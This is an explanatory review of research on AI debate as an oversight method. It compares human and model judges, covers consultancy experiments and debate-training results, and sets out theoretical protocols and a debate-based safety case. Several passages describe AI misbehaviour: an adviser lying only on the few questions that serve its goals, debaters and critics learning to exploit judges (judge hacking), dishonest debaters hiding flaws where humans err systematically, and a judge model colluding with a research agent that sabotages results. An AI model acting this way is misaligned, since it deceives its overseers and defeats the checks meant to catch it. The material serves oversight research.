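In the second, more demanding experiment, Recchia's team hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes checking it online without other AI systems. Half also received a list of questions GPT-4 had written that they might research. One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, and the first suggestion on the list was to look up what one of those words means.

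| Share of correct answers | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 75% |
| People with the AI's help | 69% | 74% |
| People with the AI's help and the extra material | 73% | 73% |

The extra material did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either experiment, and in both, people did no better than they would have by always trusting the AI. Participants in the first experiment were right 55% of the time before the conversation, so the AI did help them, but the group without the two arguments ended up significantly less accurate than the AI alone.

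In the first experiment, the AI's original answer was wrong on one of each participant's four questions, or 192 times in all. Participants corrected 72 of these wrong answers but rejected about 100 of the 576 correct ones, so they were less accurate overall than the AI's original answers. Twenty of the 72 corrections owed little to the participants, because GPT-3.5 switched to supporting the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced together useful information from its replies, or both. Wrong answers would be harder to detect if the model defended them consistently.

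When the AI was wrong, participants who had read both arguments moved less towards its answer and were significantly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but its result is the most favourable to debate. If the adviser had been wrong more often, the same benefit would have had a larger effect on the overall score.

This was also the closest either experiment came to debate. The two arguments did not respond to each other, and participants then talked with a single AI. The second experiment had no opposing argument. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) limit their negative result to the simple methods they tried and note that they did not test debates with several turns.

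The research questions in the second experiment may have been poor. Experts looked at the twelve cases in which GPT-4 was wrong and judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a layperson towards the correct answer. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the suggestions did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when Recchia's team paid a $15 bonus for most correct answers.

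Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. The best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but this wide spread suggests that seeing the AI's answer brought the scores of both good and bad researchers closer to the AI's own accuracy of 75%.

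### Growing more confident in wrong answers

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, believe and remember whatever supports an existing opinion. To detect it, Recchia and colleagues had participants in the second experiment state a probability for each answer at the start, after reading GPT-4's answer, and again after their own research. They converted each participant's probability p for GPT-4's answer into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale 50% is 0, about 73% is 1 and about 88% is 2, so a change of one percentage point counts for more near 0% or 100% than near 50%.

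Confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose on average between the second and third estimates, in both groups and in both waves, though less than confidence in the correct answers did. If research corrects mistakes, confidence in the wrong answers should have fallen. One participant said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI had to be right. Others checked whether their findings matched GPT-4's reasoning, some of which was usually correct.

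Such comments fit confirmation bias, but confidence may also have risen because a question that misleads GPT-4 can mislead even an open-minded person who searches the web. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the participants with many people who researched the same questions without knowing GPT-4's answer, and the group of ten is too small for that.

Judges in debate experiments usually don't know which answer the AI would give if asked directly, though people judging debates in practice often might. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. That person can guess what the model will say and has seen it be right about many other things. The researchers suggest that future experiments show judges the AI's own answer before the debate, to test whether debate can overcome the judges'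 trust in that answer.

Recchia and colleagues also questioned a 2022 finding by Bowman's team that people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions in that experiment, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly, an average of 4.5 against 5.6. Recchia's team suspects that people answered what they already knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer, a strategy that would stop working once models know everything their users know. But harder questions may also have led to longer conversations, and the pattern did not appear in the questions about QuALITY stories.

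### Has any method beaten open consultancy since?

Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025, and again in 2026, that they knew of no public test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy when the judges were human and the adviser was a modern frontier model. Later experiments have come close, but none seems to have tested debate under these conditions and found an advantage over open consultancy.

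The best result for people comes from a Google DeepMind paper, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). An AI checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual errors and was right 87.7% of the time. People rated the same sentences, and replacing the AI's verdict with their majority verdict on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident raised accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the AI's search results and the quotes it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict.

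This method was more accurate than blind trust in the AI, which Recchia's participants could not beat, but it was not clearly better than open consultancy. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual raters were right 73.3% of the time with the quotes alone and 69.8% when they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, a difference that could be due to chance. With a one-turn debate they were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without help. This was a weak version of debate, because the model had not been trained to argue for both sides and raters had at least twice as much to read as with any other kind of help. The gain from the quotes disappeared in a later round, after raters had become better at the task.

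Two studies from 2026 covering a wider range of tasks show why people with AI help so often do little better than the AI alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions, but the model alone scored 37.7%. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected verdicts from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI systems. Groups of three without help corrected 36.7% of one model's mistakes, while groups that saw up to three possible answers from the model, with reasons, corrected 20.6%. The groups with help also accepted more of the model's correct answers, so their overall accuracy barely changed.

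People sometimes improve on their adviser's answers. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes. On most of the legal requirements they checked, they also did better with the assistant than it did alone. This is a success for open consultancy, and it raises the standard for debate.

Carro and colleagues' 2026 debates do not show how debate compares with open consultancy, because their consultant also had to defend assigned answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did make that comparison in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and found an advantage for debate in three of five pairings of models, but their judges were language models too.

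### The case for an adviser that is forced to be wrong

A researcher who had worked on the consultancy experiments defended their design in a reply to *Open consultancy*. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by accepting every answer, which makes it hard to tell whether one method gives judges more useful information than another. Assigning the answers at random removes this advantage. The researcher never meant consultancy as a practical way to get answers. Roger accepted it as a tool for improving debate, but thought that anyone asking how to use untrustworthy experts should compare debate with the best alternative.

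The researcher also pointed out that a model trained through debate would choose its own answer, because it would learn which answers tend to win. A fair comparison with open consultancy therefore requires a debate in which the judge knows which answer the model would choose and the model's estimate of that answer's chance of winning.

Making the adviser sometimes argue for a wrong answer has a second justification, which concerns safety more than experimental design. A deceptive AI system would gain nothing by lying on ordinary questions. Suppose it answers 990 questions about law and medicine truthfully and lies on ten where lying serves its goals, such as whether the code it has written contains a hidden flaw. A judge who always trusts it will be right 99% of the time and miss all ten lies, and the system's high average accuracy may even make those lies easier to believe. Consultancy measures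 how often a judge would catch them. Open consultancy measures whether a method improves on the answers people could already get by asking an AI.

However, consultancy imitates a deceptive adviser imperfectly. Its judges are on their guard because they expect a lie half the time, but people who have heard 990 true answers may not be. Recchia's participants expected the AI to be right and mostly failed to notice when it was wrong. Researchers could combine the two conditions by letting the adviser choose its answer on most questions and making it lie on a few. They could then report separately how many lies judges catch and how many correct answers they reject.

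## Language models in place of human judges

Much of the research on debate since 2023 has used language models as judges instead of people. The judge is usually a weaker model than the debaters. Whether the results apply to people depends on whether such a model makes the same kinds of mistakes as a person.

### Why researchers use model judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used models as "stand-ins for human judges" to save money and try out ideas faster. The study made about five million calls to language models. Carro and colleagues later collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, sessions averaged about 11 minutes per person. At that pace, 75,000 verdicts would take nearly 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work.

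A model judge also makes experiments easier to repeat. Researchers can use the same version of the model throughout. They can show it a debate twice with a single detail changed, because it won't remember the first showing. Model judges are also useful for training debaters, which takes far more verdicts than people could supply, as Irving and colleagues predicted in 2018.

Language models may also be the judges when debate is used in practice. Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 work on training, consider it natural for a developer to have its previous model judge the next one. In that case, experiments with weak model judges are small-scale tests of the arrangement developers would use.

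If people are to do the judging, however, these experiments are informative only if the weak model makes the same kinds of mistakes as a person. Equal accuracy is not enough. Suppose a person and a model each judge 100 debates and get 70 right, but the person's mistakes mostly involve statistics and the model's mostly involve long arguments. Debaters trained with the model as judge would learn to write at length, which might not fool the person, and would have no reason to learn the statistical tricks that would.

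### Two studies from 2024

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of two-answer questions. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. In three sets, only the debaters could read the article a question was about. In the others, which included maths, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but its advantage over letting the judge answer alone depended on whether information was hidden from the judge. When the judge could not see the article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though all the judges did better when they could read the article than when they relied on debate. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. It lowered the accuracy of the weakest judge and of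 Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself.

The researchers suspected that the result was partly due to how models are trained. Developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly, so models may be unfamiliar with judging debates. If so, a model may gain less from debate than an equally able person would. They named the lack of human judges as a limitation of their study.

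They also compared the two methods when the AI system defended the answer it would have chosen. Judges caught many more of its wrong answers with debate than with open consultancy, but also rejected more of its correct ones. Since the system chose correctly 71% to 88% of the time, debate did not raise overall accuracy.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tried to make GPT-4 Turbo judge more like a person by fine-tuning it on human verdicts from the story debates of Michael's and Khan's teams. Before this training, the model agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants were right only half the time.

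The debaters were copies of a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B, and argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. During training, a debater wrote two versions of each speech, and the researchers let the debate continue from both. They then trained the debater to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the answer the debater was defending. The training did not require knowing which answer was correct. The trained debaters beat the untrained ones 82.5% of the time, and the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate when judging the trained debaters. Training consultants in the same way made them more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

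Arnesen and colleagues also separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal. The judge was right 68% of the time with a single consultant, 75% with speeches by two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides, a possibility that Michael's experiment with people had left open.

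The researchers also tested their debaters and consultants with a different judge, an ordinary GPT-4o. The debaters that had done best before the first judge also did best before the second (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultants seem to have learned partly what persuaded one particular judge, while the debaters seem to have learned something more general. For example, trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as untrained ones. But both judges were models from the same company, so this is only weak evidence that the debaters' skills would work on people.

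### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues (2026) returned to tasks in which the judge can see everything. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of the model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition was open consultancy, which had no critic.

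The researchers measured the judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores at most 50 out of 100, however many solutions are correct.

| Task | Debater (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Debate's lead over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 points |
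| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 points |

The first three leads are statistically significant. In these pairings the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true of the last two pairings. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of testing it.

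In one successful case, a program had to build a tree of *n* points whose branch sizes add up to a given number *s*. The program rejected a request only if *s* was smaller than *n*. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. For three points that is 5, so a total of 3 is impossible, but the program would not reject it. The judge had approved the program without a critic, but now worked through the example and rejected it.

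In one failed case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong result when *n* was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled 0 separately, and approved the program.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the successful pairings, removing all later replies left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. The judge's instructions mattered more than the later replies. When the researchers simplified them for the first pairing in the table, debate's lead fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. A model judge gives repeatable results, but they may depend on how the researcher worded its task.

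The two conditions are a hypothesis based on only five pairings, but researchers could test them on people. They would compare the critic's accuracy with that of people who see only the solution, then observe whether people check the critic's objections. Someone who cannot read code may be unable to check them, no matter how good the critic is.

Elasky and colleagues also held pilot debates on maths problems, but the models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. Finding a flaw in the reasoning therefore did not show that the answer was wrong.

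### Training models to win

Even if debate improves verdicts on finished solutions, it may not work in training, where a model can adapt to the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this in 2026 with competition-style maths problems. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to write solutions and to criticise them. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained and gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

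Without a critic, the solver learned to influence the judge in ways unrelated to the maths, and its accuracy peaked and then fell. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy peaked about two points higher and stayed near that level. A model trained with the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key.

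The researchers considered the stability more important than the two extra points. On tasks without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy has peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The solver then learned to exploit the judge sooner. Adding a critic slowed this down. Letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further and brought accuracy close to the level reached with the normal judge and a critic. Such replies may therefore be useful in training, even though they made no difference in Elasky's experiment.

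The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues believe that without such restrictions, judge hacking is the normal result of debate training.

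Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time on easier maths problems. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse. Both can happen at once because a judge that rejects many correct solutions still rewards accuracy if it rejects wrong ones more often. But its verdicts are then a poor guide to whether any particular solution is right.

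Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data. People differ from AI systems in many more ways, so human judgment may fail differently.

### People and models on the same material

Carro and colleagues also had models judge debates from the collection they had used with people.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
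| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the models, only GPT-5.2's gain and the loss for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, are statistically significant. Before the debate, all of the models in the table were far more accurate than the people, probably because their training data covered the topics. They were weaker than the debaters on general tests, but on these questions they already had the facts that a debate could have given them. For most of them, a debate could therefore lower accuracy much more than it could raise it.

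To make the comparison closer, the researchers instructed models to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief about a topic. This lowered their accuracy before the debate to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised it by about 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 7 for GPT-4o, but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

The differences were larger among judges with mistaken beliefs. People in this group went from 20.0% correct to 44.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The instructions may explain part of this, because the models were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that kept giving the wrong answer may have been following the first instruction, whereas the people actually held their mistaken beliefs.

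Groups of models also behaved differently from groups of people. Discussing a debate left people's accuracy unchanged, but it raised the accuracy of panels of seven judges, drawn from different models and given different personas, from 58.3% to 64.3%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When copies voted instead, seven were not significantly more accurate than three, as expected if copies of a model make the same mistakes.

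Rahman and colleagues tried to imitate each of their human judges by giving GPT-4o a persona that matched the participant's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters also knew the persona, these judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The researchers think this suggests that such judges could supervise advanced AI systems. However, the persona judges imitated people's accuracy less closely than GPT-4o without a persona did.

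Their agreement figures support the same conclusion. After debates, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Suppose the person and the model without a persona are each wrong in about 30 of 100 debates. They disagree in 32, and because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them is wrong in each of those. They therefore share about 14 mistakes, just under half of the person's total. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share about 9.

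The model with a persona is wrong about 22 of the 100 and disagrees with the person on 34, so they share 9 mistakes. The personas made the model more accurate but apparently no better at predicting which debates people misjudge. These estimates assume that the published accuracy figures apply to the same debates. Two people would not always agree either, so the fairest comparison would be with how often a second person gives the same verdict as the first.

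### What carries over to people

Results from model judges match those from human judges more closely on which method works better than on how much better it works. Rahman and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy for people and for every type of model judge they tested, but by 10 points for people and 19 for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Even the ranking may not match, since Carro and colleagues found that people improved with debate but not with consultancy, while Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate with both.

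Failures with model judges deserve more weight than successes. When a critic learns to win by writing at length, training has taught it to exploit a systematic error in the judge. People make such errors too, and Parrish's judges slightly favoured longer arguments. A success shows that training did not lead debaters to exploit a damaging weakness in one model. People may have weaknesses that the model lacks, and debaters trained against the model would not have learned to exploit them.

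Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, because those verdicts were on other debaters and their own debaters then changed during training. To find out whether people would still have agreed with the judge, researchers would have to show them debates from the beginning and end of training. Neither Arnesen and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues (2026) report doing this.

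## What debate proposals now assume about the judge

The 2018 theorem assumed a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. Theorists spent most of the following years making the assumptions about debaters more realistic. In their newer protocols, a person often has to make only one small check, but the outcome still depends on that check. Since 2025, some of the same researchers have treated the reliability of this check as a separate problem that requires experiments with people.

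### Writing out every step

In the original game, the honest debater may have to work through exponentially many steps to know which branch to attack, which no real AI system could do. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras aimed for a more practical game, in which the honest debater needs little more effort than it takes to solve the problem and people answer the same number of questions however long the task is.

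One debater writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The opponent points to a step it considers wrong, and the person judges that step. If the task is to draft a contract, for example, the person reads the same small number of sentences whether the contract has ten pages or a thousand.

Because every step is written out, the opponent can check each one, so an obfuscated argument no longer works. But the debaters also can't take the short path through the tree of arguments. An AI system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, even the pieces nobody questions.

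Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also extend their results to a human judge who answers partly at random, and check the main theorem for this case in the proof-checking language Lean. The extension covers a person who says yes to the same question 80% of the time, since repeating the question reveals their usual answer, but it doesn't help when that answer is wrong.

### Estimating instead of refuting

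*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought back the short path and changed the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely her claims are to be true.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
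3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. Alice gains points if these new probabilities contradict Bob's earlier one in the direction she named, and loses points if they contradict it in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

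Suppose Bob gives a claim a 60% probability and Alice says this is too low. If his probabilities for the subclaims imply that the claim is 90% likely, she gains 0.3 points on average. If they imply 50%, she loses 0.1.

In earlier versions of debate, an obfuscated argument could win because the opponent had to choose the subclaim that contains the flaw. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. In the new protocol, Bob can say that one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice then has to bet that one of these probabilities is wrong. If she bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so she gains nothing on average.

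Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can defend himself in this way against any dishonest Alice, averaged over many questions. He needs somewhat more computing power than she does to find probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth. The computing power required grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so each round can have only a few.

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice, because small doubts about ten true subclaims can add up to complete disbelief in the claim they support. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the truth of each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, so a smaller ρ is better.

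Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a medical review in which 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works. If two of the eight are wrong, there is no longer a majority. When those two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a 1/4 probability of being wrong, but the conclusion fails every time. Since 4 × 1/4 = 1, ρ is 4. In a chain of ten steps that must all hold, if one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has a 1/10 probability of being wrong, but the conclusion again fails every time, so ρ is 10. For a chain of 100 steps, ρ is 100. Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence are therefore more stable than long deductions. For software, stability would mean having enough tests that the case for the code still holds if any one of them is in doubt.

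If Alice has no stable argument, Bob can defeat her even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues tolerate this because the protocol then rejects a true answer rather than accepting a false one.

The payoff guaranteed to an honest Alice is also small. Over d levels of subclaims, it averages at least 1/ρ^(d+1), on a scale where the last round is worth at most one point. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that is 1/4,096 of a point. Unless Bob's errors stay well below this, we can't learn anything about Alice's honesty from her payoff. So even if the theorem is correct, the signal could be too weak for training.

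An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

### Reading 23 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bits of a debate the judge has to read, where bits are the zeros and ones in which the debaters write.

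Suppose answering a question takes about a million elementary operations (2²⁰), each of which combines two earlier bits. Alice writes down the result of every operation. Bob either accepts them all or gives the number of one that is wrong. To settle the debate, the judge reads only 23 bits: 20 for the number Bob gives, and three for that operation's result and its two inputs. With a billion operations, the judge would need to read 33 bits.

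Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this step cross-examination, but unlike in OpenAI's physics debates, it does not involve questioning an earlier copy of a debater. They prove that something similar works for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. The number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every part of the question, the judge must read nearly that many bits, and letting the judge choose at random what to read does not help with these problems.

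They take this as a sign that people could oversee complex tasks with very few judgments. But the time a person needs for each bit varies widely. Checking an elementary operation takes a moment, while checking the last step of a medical argument may take an hour of reading. The proof also goes back to assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads the 23 bits.

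### How the theorems define a correct answer

Theorists usually represent human judgment as an "oracle", a black box that answers any question put to it. Li and colleagues still used this model in October 2026, with the oracle's yes or no standing for the human verdict. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes protocols in which a single AI system, rather than two debaters, has to prove its answer, and these protocols also concern computations that consult an oracle.

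In such a model, the correct answer is whatever a very long procedure would reach if it could consult the oracle as often as needed. The theorems guarantee that a short debate leads to the same answer, but not that the answer is true. If people consistently and wrongly believe that 91 is prime, then 91 counts as prime. In prover-estimator debate, Bob would do best to give that claim a high probability, because the last round rewards him for predicting the human verdict.

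The 2018 assumption of a judge "free of error" has therefore hardly weakened in the theory, and it is now part of the definition of a correct answer. The stability requirement does not change this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it natural because human judgments are imprecise, and it rules out arguments in which many slight doubts would decide the outcome. But it does not rule out arguments that rest on a mistaken belief everyone confidently shares, because that belief would not produce those doubts.

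### Where the safety case needs evidence about people

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving treat the truth of human judgments as a separate premise. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for considering a system safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. Developers train it through debate and keep training it while they use it.

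Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play that well, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps this share small while the agent is in use.
4. The setting is safe even with that many wrong answers.

The second claim involves human judgment. Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge decide every path. M would be impractical to run. The researchers have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, which is the kind of result theorists prove, and that M's answers are mostly true, which no theorem can show.

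Whether M finds the truth depends on three further premises. Trees of arguments must be a good way of reaching true conclusions, small deviations from M must not change its answers (the stability condition again), and the judges must be reliable. Because the judge would usually be a model that imitates people, reliability requires that people have only limited systematic error about the world and that the model has only limited systematic error in imitating them. Buhl and colleagues set random errors aside, since these should cancel out over many training debates.

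Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to gather evidence about human judges. In mathematics, experimenters could compare verdicts with known answers. In fields without an answer key, they could only check whether the verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that results from mathematics may not carry over to other fields, that people may have undiscovered biases, and that it is unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. The judge model could also fail to imitate human judges if it deliberately misrepresents human opinion, perhaps in collusion with the agent. They expect good human input to be "one of the most challenging parts of this safety case".

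The existing experiments supply little of the evidence these proposals need. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, judges read whole exchanges about a story. The safety case requires judges' error rate on the small questions at the ends of branches, counting only those that well-trained debaters would lead them to. No experiment with people has measured this, which would involve training debaters to win, collecting the final questions, and finding out how often people answer them wrongly and whether different people make the same mistakes.

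A judge who sees only the end of a branch may also fail to notice that a word changed meaning earlier in the branch, as "displacement" did in OpenAI's iceberg debate. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that cross-examination prevents this trick but prover-estimator debate does not. They hope a later protocol can combine the two.

They make the task easier by limiting the agent to empirical and conceptual questions about AI research, where they expect less moral and emotional bias. This is a narrower aim than in 2019, when Irving and Askell were most interested in questions of value. Research may not be easy to judge either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the objection that debate lacks a good way to combine correlated evidence. For example, ten safety tests that share a flaw can look like ten separate confirmations. A judge might check and accept each test, but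 would be wrong to count them as independent.

### Why repeated mistakes are worse than random ones

Suppose a debate can end in any of 1,000 small questions, and the judge answers 1% of such questions wrongly.

If the mistakes are random, the judge has a 1% chance of error on every question. Alice's false argument contains one flaw, and Bob leads the debate to it. Wherever the flaw is, Alice wins 1% of the time. Over 10,000 training debates, her lies are rewarded about 100 times and punished about 9,900 times, so she learns not to lie. Asking three people and taking the majority reduces her chance of winning to about 0.03%.

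If the mistakes are systematic, the judge is always wrong on the same 10 questions and always right on the other 990, so the average error rate is still 1%. But if Alice learns which 10 they are, she can build her argument so that its flaw falls on one of them. Even if Bob plays perfectly and leads the debate to the flaw, the judge sides with Alice. If she can do this in half of the debates in which she lies, she wins half of those debates.

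Recursive debate makes this worse in two ways. First, a judge who makes only one small check doesn't see the other evidence that might lead someone reading the whole exchange to reject a false conclusion. Second, a longer argument has more places to hide a flaw. If it ends in a million questions, the same 1% gives Alice 10,000 to choose from.

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, UK AISI distinguishes between the questions people normally encounter and the questions trained debaters would bring them. A judge may be wrong far more often on the debaters' questions.

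The same post contains a possible remedy. Before the debate, Bob commits to a rule that marks certain questions as ones people are likely to get wrong. An honest Bob would mark the question of whether 91 is prime, for example. He may mark at most 1% of ordinary questions, and the experimenters check this limit with a random sample. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob decides the answer himself.

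A dishonest Bob would mark the questions that an honest Alice depends on, so her argument has to survive the loss of any 1% of the answers. An argument would fail if it had 1,000 steps that all have to hold, because Bob needs to overturn only one. Alice needs several independent reasons for her conclusion, much as she does in prover-estimator debate. The proposal works in theory for debaters with unlimited computing power, but it is unclear what happens when their power is limited.

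One reader asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions without an answer key. The respondent suggested that experimenters could compare ordinary verdicts with those of larger teams who have more expertise and time. Alternatively, developers could raise the permitted error rate until the protocol stops being useful, then lower it slightly. This second option sets the rate by what is practical rather than what is safe, and the respondent conceded that it "isn't amazing".

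### What juries could add

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols: A call for solutions*, a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, is about this danger. Judge hacking means winning debates by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of being right. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper gives a theoretical argument that such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that juries whose members make different mistakes might reduce the risk. Experiments have shown that judge hacking does occur in training, at least when models are trained against model judges.

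The example with a million final questions shows how much a jury could help. Each judge in the table is wrong on 10,000 of them. The judges' mistakes are unrelated in the middle column, while in the last column the judges have half of their mistakes in common.

| Size of jury | Majority wrong, unrelated mistakes | Majority wrong, half of mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | about 300 | about 5,075 |
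| 7 | fewer than 1 | about 5,000 |

Seven judges with unrelated mistakes would leave Alice almost nowhere to hide a flaw. If the judges share half of their mistakes, she still has 5,000 places to hide one, and adding judges does not remove any of them. Voudouris, Witte and Akata therefore consider it crucial to test juries on the worst claims a debater could reach, not on average ones. Carro's team assigned the statements to its debaters, so its experiments on voting and discussion measure only average performance.

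Those experiments still provide some early evidence on how juries go wrong. When copies of one model discussed a debate, judges in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted the correct one. This happened even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern was reversed in panels of different models, which supports the case for diversity. But the members of those panels also had different personas, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

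### A second call to social scientists

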